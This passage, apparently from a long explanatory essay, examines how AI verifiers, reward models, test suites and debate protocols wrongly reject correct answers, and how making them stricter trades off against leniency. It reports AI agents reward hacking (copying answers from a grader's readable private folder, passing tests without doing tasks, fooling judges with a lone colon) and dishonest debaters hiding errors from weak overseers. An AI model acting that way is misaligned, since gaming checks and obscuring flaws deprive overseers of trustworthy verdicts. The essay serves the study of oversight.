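Some of the remaining rejections may have been reasonable. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the key, but their prompt asked graders to identify any mistakes. A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, particularly when there are only a few options to choose from. If a grader rejects it for its reasoning, the study records a false negative. Lucky answers probably make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard problems, because sound reasoning succeeds less often there. Gupta and Joshi point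 out that if a reward is meant to encourage valid reasoning, accepting such an answer is the error.

The answer key can also be debatable. One false negative that Zhou and colleagues reprint comes from a logic benchmark. The premises are that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and the question is whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. A Llama model gave this answer after some muddled reasoning, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected it on the grounds that the answer should be "no". Most people would agree with the grader unless they were told to ignore what they know about animals.

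So the true rate of unreasonable rejection on hard problems is probably below 49%, but we would have to read the responses to know how far below. The Alice and Bob case shows that some of these rejections are clear mistakes by the grader.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

A reward model also grades answers without a key, but it outputs only a score, so a developer who wants to label answers correct or incorrect has to choose a threshold.

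El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured the error rates of three reward models used in this way. For mathematics, they set aside about 1,500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. For programming tasks, they added bugs to make answers wrong.

| Reward model | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
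|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school mathematics | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 23.3% | 53.0% | 0.24 |

Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM is the clearest example here of a verifier that errs by rejecting correct answers. It rejected almost two in five of them, yet it had the highest J of the three. Difficulty can't be the main reason, because these are children's arithmetic problems and Nvidia built the model to judge much harder mathematics.

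The model's training suggests another explanation. According to *AceMath* (2024), Nvidia trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss, a formula that rewards the model for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. This loss depends only on the differences between scores. If *a* and *b* are the scores of two answers to the same question, the model's estimate of the probability that the first is better is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), which stays the same if ten is added to both scores.

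Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer to one question 3 and a wrong answer 1, and scores the correct answer to another question −1 and a wrong answer −3. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0 accepts both answers to the first question and rejects both answers to the second. A model can therefore be good at choosing the best of several answers and still reject many correct ones when a developer applies the same threshold to every question. AceMath-7B-RM does well on some ranking tests. It scored 92.6% on the mathematics part of RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, but only 57.8% on a stricter test called RewardMATH.

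The 39.2% thus depends on both the model and the threshold. The 2.0% may be too favorable, because a changed number in an otherwise correct solution could be easier to notice than a mistake a model makes on its own.

Reward models may also give low scores to answers that look unlike their training data. A reward model can learn to rely on features that usually accompany correct answers, such as a familiar layout or a standard sequence of steps, and a correct answer without those features may score badly. As evidence that form affects scores, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a reward model that scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

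This experiment shows how much wording can raise a score, but not how many correct answers score too low because of their wording. AceMath-7B-RM may have had this problem on GSM8K if it was judging the official solutions, which are short and written by people. Comparing its scores for the same solutions written in several styles would show whether it did.

### How experts treat new ideas

An answer can be hard to check, new, or both. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty. Lu and colleagues came somewhat closer to novelty by measuring how much the grader's own solutions resembled those it was judging. The graders tended to favor answers like their own. This might lead them to reject unfamiliar correct answers, but the study mainly found that they accepted familiar wrong ones.

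The best evidence on how novelty itself affects grading comes from human reviewers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues describe a competition they ran for medical research grants, in which they randomly assigned proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who scored 15 each. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in earlier publications. Highly novel proposals received lower scores.

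The random assignment rules out the possibility that the new ideas went to harsher reviewers, but it can't show that the low scores were mistakes. A grant proposal has no correct answer, and proposals that combine distant subjects may fail more often. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because knowing the subject well helped them see more of the flaws.

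In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 that became the most cited, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

The journals accepted only about 6% of the manuscripts, so a lottery with the same acceptance rate would have had a fair chance of missing all 14 as well. On average, the journals' judgments were informative. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers they sent out for review, and papers that reviewers scored low received fewer than those they scored high. Citations measure influence, not correctness or novelty, so the study can't show how often the journals rejected sound work because it was new.

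Heegner's proof is a clearer example than anything in these two studies because it was correct but unfamiliar and hard to follow. It is only one case, though, and people remember it partly because the mathematicians who rejected it were wrong.

### Most AI judges accept too much

The evidence suggests that most AI judges that write out a judgment are too lenient rather than too skeptical. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On the same problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. They report a similar pattern for judges that grade against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science rubrics.

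Some AI judges are also very easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the tests where judges approved a lone colon, single symbols and stock phrases that introduce reasoning raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

Ordinary wrong answers from a strong model can fool graders just as well. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, how often graders caught wrong answers depended mostly on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Most graders in this comparison accepted well over 70% of correct answers, and nearly all of those from the strongest models, partly because the team had to use problems that even the weakest model had solved at least once.

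Zhou and colleagues give an example in which two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the two numbers have an even sum. The sum is even if both people pick odd primes, which has a probability of 25/36, or if both pick 2, which has a probability of 1/36. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

The Llama model listed the cases correctly but then contradicted itself by concluding that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the response. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36, but its solution was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it, although it had solved the same problem correctly when grading the Llama model. Comparing answers with their own solutions makes graders reject correct answers to hard problems, but here it would have caught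 a wrong answer to an easier one.

Most answers to hard problems are wrong, so a grader with a moderate false-positive rate can wrongly accept more answers than it wrongly rejects, even if its false-negative rate is high. For example, if only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, a grader with the 49% false-negative rate from the hardest problems and the 33.6% false-positive rate of the verifier above would reject 49 correct answers and accept about 302 wrong ones.

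People who check AI answers can also be too trusting. Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right, and asked them to judge its answers. In one of their two studies, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Journal editors, by contrast, know in advance that they will have to reject most submissions. Part of the difference between skeptical experts and trusting users may come from what each group expects to find.

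## How making a verifier stricter raises wrongful rejection

Since most AI judges are too lenient, developers have good reason to make them stricter. Raising the acceptance threshold can reject many correct answers. In the invented example from the first section, the last increase removed 24 wrong answers and 120 correct ones. Developers also require several checks to pass, train verifiers on mistakes that are hard to catch, mark down answers on which reward models disagree, and write more demanding tests. The losses from these changes range from hardly any correct answers to, in one case, all of them.

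### Requiring every check to pass

A language model grading a difficult proof may miss an error on one reading and find it on the next. Pessimistic verification therefore runs the check several times and rejects the proof if any run reports an error.

Suppose one run accepts a correct proof with probability *t* and rejects a wrong one with probability *n*, and the runs are independent. A correct proof gets through *k* runs only if every run accepts it. A wrong proof gets through only if every run misses the error, which each does with probability 1 − *n*. So:

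- TPR = *t*^*k*
- TNR = 1 − (1 − *n*)^*k*

For a lenient judge with *t* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.40, this gives:

| Runs | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Up to five runs, the gain in caught errors outweighs the loss of correct proofs, at least if both count equally. After that, few errors are left to catch, but each new run still rejects 5% of the remaining correct proofs.

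A majority vote would protect the correct proofs, but it wouldn't solve the judge's main problem, which is that it misses errors. If each run catches an error 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent runs will catch it only about 27% of the time.

Real runs are far from independent, because the same model checks the same proof each time. If unusual notation makes the model reject a proof once, it will probably do so again. Suppose the model always accepts nine in ten correct proofs and accepts the remaining tenth half the time. Its TPR for a single run is still 95%. Eight runs reject nearly all of that tenth, so the TPR falls to 90%, rather than the 66% expected from independent runs. An error that the model never detects will likewise pass any number of runs. When runs differ only by chance, the formulas for independent runs therefore give the lowest TPR and the highest TNR that repetition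 can produce.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, provide a real example. They trained a verifier for university-level proofs and then required eight runs to agree:

| | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight runs, if they were independent | 19% | over 99.9% |
| Eight runs, as measured | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Repetition lowered the TPR much less than the formula predicts, but it also achieved less. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the drop in TPR amounts to fewer than two proofs and gives only a rough idea of how much repetition raises wrongful rejection.

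Using several models instead of running one repeatedly may not help much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

### Valid proofs that a strong model rejects

The 94 proofs belong to a larger set of 888, which language models wrote for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end. They marked errors as fatal if they broke the argument and as recoverable if a small correction would fix them. A proof counted as fully correct only if it had neither. Kong and colleagues published the benchmark in July 2026 and tested 11 models as verifiers, without showing them a reference solution. Five of them show the range:

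| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Invalid proofs rejected (TNR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 4.8 shows the leniency the previous section described. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) caught almost twice as many invalid proofs but also rejected about one valid proof in five.

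The researchers examined 95 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's wrongful rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The model had treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless notation choices as real errors. In one of the paper's brief examples, a verifier rejected a valid argument about stability because it "uses a standard linearization approximation without restating the routine intermediate derivation". Linearization replaces a complicated system near its resting point with a simpler one, and mathematicians seldom repeat the derivation. In another example, a verifier rejected a proof that constructed a family of sets from closed intervals because the proof didn't use open ones, although both give the same family.

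Graders in the previous section often rejected correct answers because they couldn't solve the problem themselves. That is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected valid proofs, since it was also the best at writing them. Kong and colleagues compared how well models wrote and graded proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs were clearly better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, although that correlation, −0.49, could be due to chance with only 11 models. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted just 53% of the valid proofs for these problems.

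Two features of the benchmark probably made the models look stricter than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers kept proofs on which a verifier had given mixed verdicts and dropped those it had judged easily. They also told the models to credit a claim only if the proof justified it adequately, and to judge gaps conservatively.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Whether a rejection is wrongful depends on whether the proof is really correct, and human graders can miss errors too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that real false negatives are rare, because current models usually give sound reasons when they point to an error. (This is a different team from the Huang, Zeng and colleagues who tested answer checkers.)

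The paper's preferred method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as any check reports an error, so it runs at most seven checks. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, this raised the share of incorrect solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected (TNR) from about 0.66 to 0.82 and lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted (TPR) from 0.92 to 0.85.

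The team then read some of the rejected solutions that had received full marks from the human graders, and judged whether the verifier's objection was sound:

| Verifier | Cases | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that for strong models, most of the apparent fall in TPR comes from mistakes in the human grades. The table supports this for Gemini. For GPT-5, it depends on whether minor errors, which were typos and easily fixed slips, justify rejecting a proof. If they don't, 11 of GPT-5's 20 rejections were wrongful. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's rejections were wrongful. The samples are small, and the people who judged them had invented the method.

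The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Kong and colleagues sorted wrongful rejections into excessive strictness, a different reading of a convention, and "other". They had no category for a real error that the experts had overlooked, so some of the 94 "over-strict" rejections may have been justified. Huang and colleagues counted a skipped step as a critical error if it was hard to fill in. The same complaint about a gap could therefore count as excessive strictness in one paper and a valuable discovery in the other. Settling this would require mathematicians who don't know either verdict to reread the disputed proofs.

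Wrongful rejections matter less if a model can try again. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until they passed verification. It scored 13 out of 42 without verification, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the method that divides the proof. Accuracy also rose on 12 other competition problems, but some revisions turned correct solutions into wrong ones, so a wrongful rejection can do damage even when the model can try again.

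### Checking a proof in pieces

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make the proof easier to check. A language model rewrites it as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results it relies on are correct. A final step, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, following a written description of how strict to be. The procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

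Their results need some translation, because they call "contains an error" the positive class, as some other papers on error detection do. This reverses the usual terms for verifiers:

| Term when "contains an error" is positive | Meaning | Term when "correct" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | a correct proof that the verifier flags | False negative |
| False negative | a flawed proof that the verifier accepts | False positive |
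| Recall | share of flawed proofs that it flags | TNR |
| Precision | share of flagged proofs that are flawed | 1 − false omission rate |

Recall tends to rise and precision tends to fall with each additional run. Barkallah and colleagues plot this as a curve and compare it with the curve for a judge that reads the original proof.

On a set of 200 solutions to competition problems, the modular method and the ordinary judge each found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per solution. On 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, a single run of the modular method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, with 77% precision. The ordinary judge found 54%, with 76% precision. Strictness alone does not explain the modular method's better results, because it found more errors without a larger share of false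 alarms.

Barkallah and colleagues show how this can work with a solution to an olympiad problem. The solution first proves that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. It later treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow. The two statements are far apart in a long proof, but the rewritten version puts them side by side. The calibrator can dismiss objections to typos and harmless ambiguities, so it also addresses the fault that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5-xhigh. Results were worse without the calibrator.

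These figures don't show how many correct proofs the method rejects. Precision depends on how many of the proofs are flawed, and 13 of the 16 research-level proofs were flawed. A verifier that rejected all 16 would have a precision of 81% at the level of whole proofs and a TPR of zero. With only three correct proofs, this set can hardly measure wrongful rejection. On 100 published research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, eight runs of the method missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. Some of those objections may have been right, because authors disclose only the errors they know about.

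### Training on mistakes that are hard to catch

A verifier can also become stricter by learning from examples of subtle errors. Kong and colleagues built theirs in stages, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters, and tested each stage on the same 94 proofs:

| Verifier after each addition | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Training that rewards correct verdicts and sound explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
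| More expert-labeled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| Added correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| Eight runs that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

The extra flawed proofs made the verifier catch more errors, but it also rejected so many more valid proofs that J fell slightly. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for the experts to label, and most of these contained errors. A model trained on such proofs can learn that rejection is usually right, whether or not it gets better at finding errors.

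To correct the imbalance, the researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them, following the experts' suggestions. They kept the repaired versions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted, which added about 1,200 correct proofs to about 2,000 expert-labeled ones. The TPR rose by almost 25 points, while the TNR fell by less than three. Repaired proofs may be especially useful because they differ from the flawed ones only in the repair, so the verifier can't rely on general appearance. But strict models selected them, so a correct proof written in a way that GPT-5.5 tends to reject would rarely be included.

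Training a judge against crude tricks, such as the lone colon mentioned earlier, should cause fewer wrongful rejections than training it against subtle errors. A colon is almost never a correct answer, so a judge can learn to reject it without rejecting real solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that still fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. A subtly flawed proof, by contrast, looks much like a correct one, so a verifier that learns to reject more flawed proofs may also reject more correct ones.

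### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

Pessimistic verification resembles an older method used with reward models. Developers train several reward models on the same data, starting each from different random settings, and use the lowest score instead of the average. The scores tend to be close together for answers that resemble the training data and to vary more for unfamiliar ones. If five models' scores for an answer follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the lowest score is on average about 1.16 × *s* below the mean.

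Suppose two correct answers have the same mean score, 2.0. One uses a familiar method, and the models' scores for it are close together (*s* = 0.1). The other uses an unusual method, and its scores vary more (*s* = 1.0). The lowest score will be about 1.88 for the familiar answer and 0.84 for the unusual one, so with a threshold of 1.5, the verifier accepts the familiar answer and rejects the unusual one.

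The penalty is used because a policy in training tends to find answers that score highly by accident, which are most common where the reward model has seen little data. But disagreement between the models is a sign that an answer is unfamiliar, not that it is wrong, so a correct answer like Heegner's proof would get the same penalty as an unfamiliar wrong one. The penalty also misses mistakes that the models share. If all five have learned to favor a confident tone, even the lowest score for a confident wrong answer will be high.

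Pessimistic verification applies the same rule to yes-or-no verdicts. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the lowest of eight verdicts is 1 only when all eight runs accept. A language model's rejection of a proof can include the location of the supposed error, so someone can check the objection, whereas a low reward score comes with no explanation.

### New tests that reject correct programs

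When a test suite accepts wrong programs, developers can add tests, and language models can now write them cheaply. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote 111 tests meant to block particular wrong fixes, and Rajan ran each one on the project's official fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected that fix.

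These tests were buggy rather than too strict. Rajan looked closely at six faulty ones and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behavior. An AI judge was little help in finding them. It returned 92 verdicts that a test would block its target, and Rajan was able to check 61 of them by running the tests. Of those, 31 were correct. In 14 other cases the test rejected the official fix, and in the remaining 16 it blocked nothing. An earlier version of the paper relied on the judge and reported nine of the 11 tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the tests from the unfiltered version of the procedure, the results confirmed only one of seven repairs that the judge had reported.

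Discarding every test that fails the official fix removes the worst tests and has little downside. But the remaining tests may still reject other correct solutions. An experiment in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly relying on this filter can go wrong.

In their method, one model tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, and a second changes the tests to block whatever worked. A third then attempts the task honestly, and the changes are kept only if it passes. For KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the team saved effort by running a reference solution in place of the third model. The changes blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution still passed because it doesn't load code that way, but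 on the task the team tested, the pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions fell from 98% before the changes to zero after them.

This strictness was not needed to stop attacks. Zhong and colleagues had the model that wrote the changes relax them after seeing the rejected solutions. Honest solutions then passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

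On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, the team used all three models from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the pass rate of its honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asks the agent to debug a logistic regression, a common statistical model. To stop agents from faking the result, the new tests compare a calculation inside the program with a reference version. This also rejects solutions that add regularization, a standard technique that changes the calculation. Unlike the blocked function in KernelBench, this check does catch cheating, so removing it would let some cheating through. Some of the lost passes may have been honest but wrong attempts that the old tests accepted.

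### Hardening that costs little

A verifier can be hardened without changing its standard for a correct answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) reduced the rate at which AI agents exploited weaknesses in their tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success rate. One measure removed a folder of the grader's private data that the agents had been able to read. An agent that had been copying answers from the folder then had to do the work, and the grader judged the result as before. When wrong answers pass because agents can access something they shouldn't, blocking that access adds no requirement that an honest solution could fail.

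Even when new tests reject correct programs, the harm may be too small to measure. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps with the same settings. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and preregistered the main analysis.

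The copy with the stricter tests did 0.20 percentage points better on tasks that neither copy had trained on, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The stricter tests therefore brought little benefit at this scale and did no visible harm.

But the stricter tests did reject some correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong. The rest included correct programs that had failed a faulty test, programs that had failed on inputs the task didn't allow, and programs that followed a different convention or ran into a time limit. The confirmed share was 68.84% in an earlier version of the audit, and it fell as Zhang recognized more of these cases. For two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

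The experiment might have missed some harm from these rejections, because Zhang also used the stricter kind of test to score both copies at the end. If training had taught a model to satisfy the quirks of those tests at the expense of other correct solutions, that could have appeared as an improvement in the scores.

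## Oversight protocols that give up some true answers by design

Engineers can prevent many of the wrongful rejections described so far, for example by fixing a buggy test or training a verifier to accept proofs that skip routine steps. But when a weak verifier judges a much stronger model, some errors remain however well the verifier is built. If it can't distinguish a false argument from a true one, it has to accept both or reject both.

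Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all correct, and the verifier has time to check ten of them at random. A dishonest model can write an imitation with one wrong step, without knowing which step is wrong. The verifier finds ten correct steps every time it checks the true argument and 99% of the time it checks the imitation. If it accepts whenever all ten are correct, its TPR is 100%, but its false-positive rate is 99%. If it requires more than that, it rejects both arguments. No decision rule based on those ten checks can give it a J above 0.01.

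An oversight protocol is a set of rules for how a weak verifier questions stronger models. A good protocol gives the verifier better evidence than ten random steps. But existing protocols can't distinguish every true argument from every imitation, so they reject some true arguments to protect soundness.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight protocol in 2018. Two strong models argue about an answer, and a person decides which one won. One model defends its argument by breaking it into subclaims, and the other challenges one of them as false. The defender then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

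*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A defender has written a large change to a program, and a challenger says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step. The challenger objects to a single step, which calls a library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

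This works if the challenger knows where the mistake is. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself, and gives two subclaims: there is no such factor below some number *X*, and there is none above it. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To say which subclaim is false, the honest debater would have to learn something about how large the factors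 are, and if it could do this reliably, it could break encryption that relies on the number.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer with a reasonable-sounding subclaim that had about an even chance of being true, then defend that subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the argument would rest on several false claims, and the debater wouldn't know which ones.

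Honest arguments can look just like this. They may also have many steps that all have to be correct, and a dishonest challenger can claim that there must be a flaw somewhere without pointing to it. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

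A challenger may also invent objections to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback, tells the critic to confirm a correct solution and treats an unfair penalty as a failure of the critic's role. These instructions may restrain a critic that recognizes the solution is correct, but they can't help when neither debater can tell whether a long argument contains a mistake.

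Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only establish an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to stay correct despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. Their evidence came from human debaters and a small set of physics problems, so it shows that obfuscation is possible but not how often trained models would use it.

### Writing out the whole argument

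One way around the problem is to forbid the defender from leaving anything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that, in its basic form, has three steps:

1. The defender writes out its entire reasoning in steps that a person could check, including its predictions of how a person would answer each question of judgment.
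2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. The defender wins if the step is correct.

An honest defender wins because every step it has written is correct. A dishonest defender must write at least one wrong step, which an honest challenger can find by working through the reasoning. Because every step is small, the challenger can't get stuck on claims that neither side knows how to settle.

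In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with *m* elementary operations. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation the challenger disputes, and three for that operation's claimed result and two inputs. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the defender still has to write out all one million results.

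The length of that record limits the method. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may learn shortcuts for solving a problem quickly, using steps that people can't judge. If the model needs 10,000 steps of its own, and each takes 10,000 simpler steps to justify to a person, the full argument has 100 million steps. The model might then reach the right answer but be unable to produce an argument that the protocol allows. Letting the debaters expand only the disputed steps would shorten the argument, but would also bring back obfuscated arguments.

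Human judgment is noisy too, which adds a second restriction. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the version of the protocol that allows for this noise. An honest defender of a true claim wins at least two thirds of the time, provided that the computation is "K-Lipschitz", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the human answers change the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. The number of human answers the verifier needs to settle a dispute grows with *K*², so arguments that are more sensitive to small errors require more answers. This number doesn't depend on the argument's length, but the constants in the protocol put it in the millions even when *K* is 1, so the theorem only shows what is possible in principle.

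### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate lets the debaters skip most of the argument again. In the 2026 paper that introduced the programming example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the challenger has to do. It no longer has to find the error. It only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the defender has to show that an estimate is off. They call the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator. The protocol works as follows:

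1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from the earlier estimate in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
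4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. When the subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover earns or loses the difference between that judgment and the estimate.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The stakes are multiplied by *ρ* each round, so the human judgment at the end matters most. These rising stakes prevent a dishonest estimator from gaining by lying early and telling the truth later, as long as the prover's argument meets a condition that also depends on *ρ*.

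That condition is called stability. Imagine that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, and that the errors may be coordinated in the most damaging way. A decomposition is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, such errors change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's own overall probability of error, as here, and proves two results for a debate with *d* levels of decomposition:

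- **Completeness:** a prover that answers the question and every subclaim correctly, and has a *ρ*-stable decomposition, earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to *c*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that can be made small with more computing effort.

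For example, if a prover answers 70% of questions correctly, a good estimator can limit its reward to 70% of what the honest prover is guaranteed, plus the margin. The prover therefore does better by answering correctly. Soundness holds even when the prover's argument is unstable or neither side can settle the subclaims.

The soundness result concerns the average over many questions, so a single debate can still reach the wrong conclusion. It also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size grows as 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, so the guarantee is useful only when *q* is small.

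### Why fragile arguments lose

Compare a claim that needs all of 100 steps to be correct with one that needs more than half of 100 tests to pass. The number of subclaims is far too large for practical use of the theorem, but it makes the difference easy to see. Suppose each estimate can be off by 1%:

| Main claim | Correct subclaims that must fail to overturn it | *ρ* | Greatest chance that 1% errors overturn it |
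|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all 100 steps, and all are correct | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Needs most of 100 tests, and 100 pass | 50 | 2 | 2% |
| Needs most of 100 tests, and 67 pass | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Needs most of 100 tests, and 51 pass | 1 | 51 | 51% |

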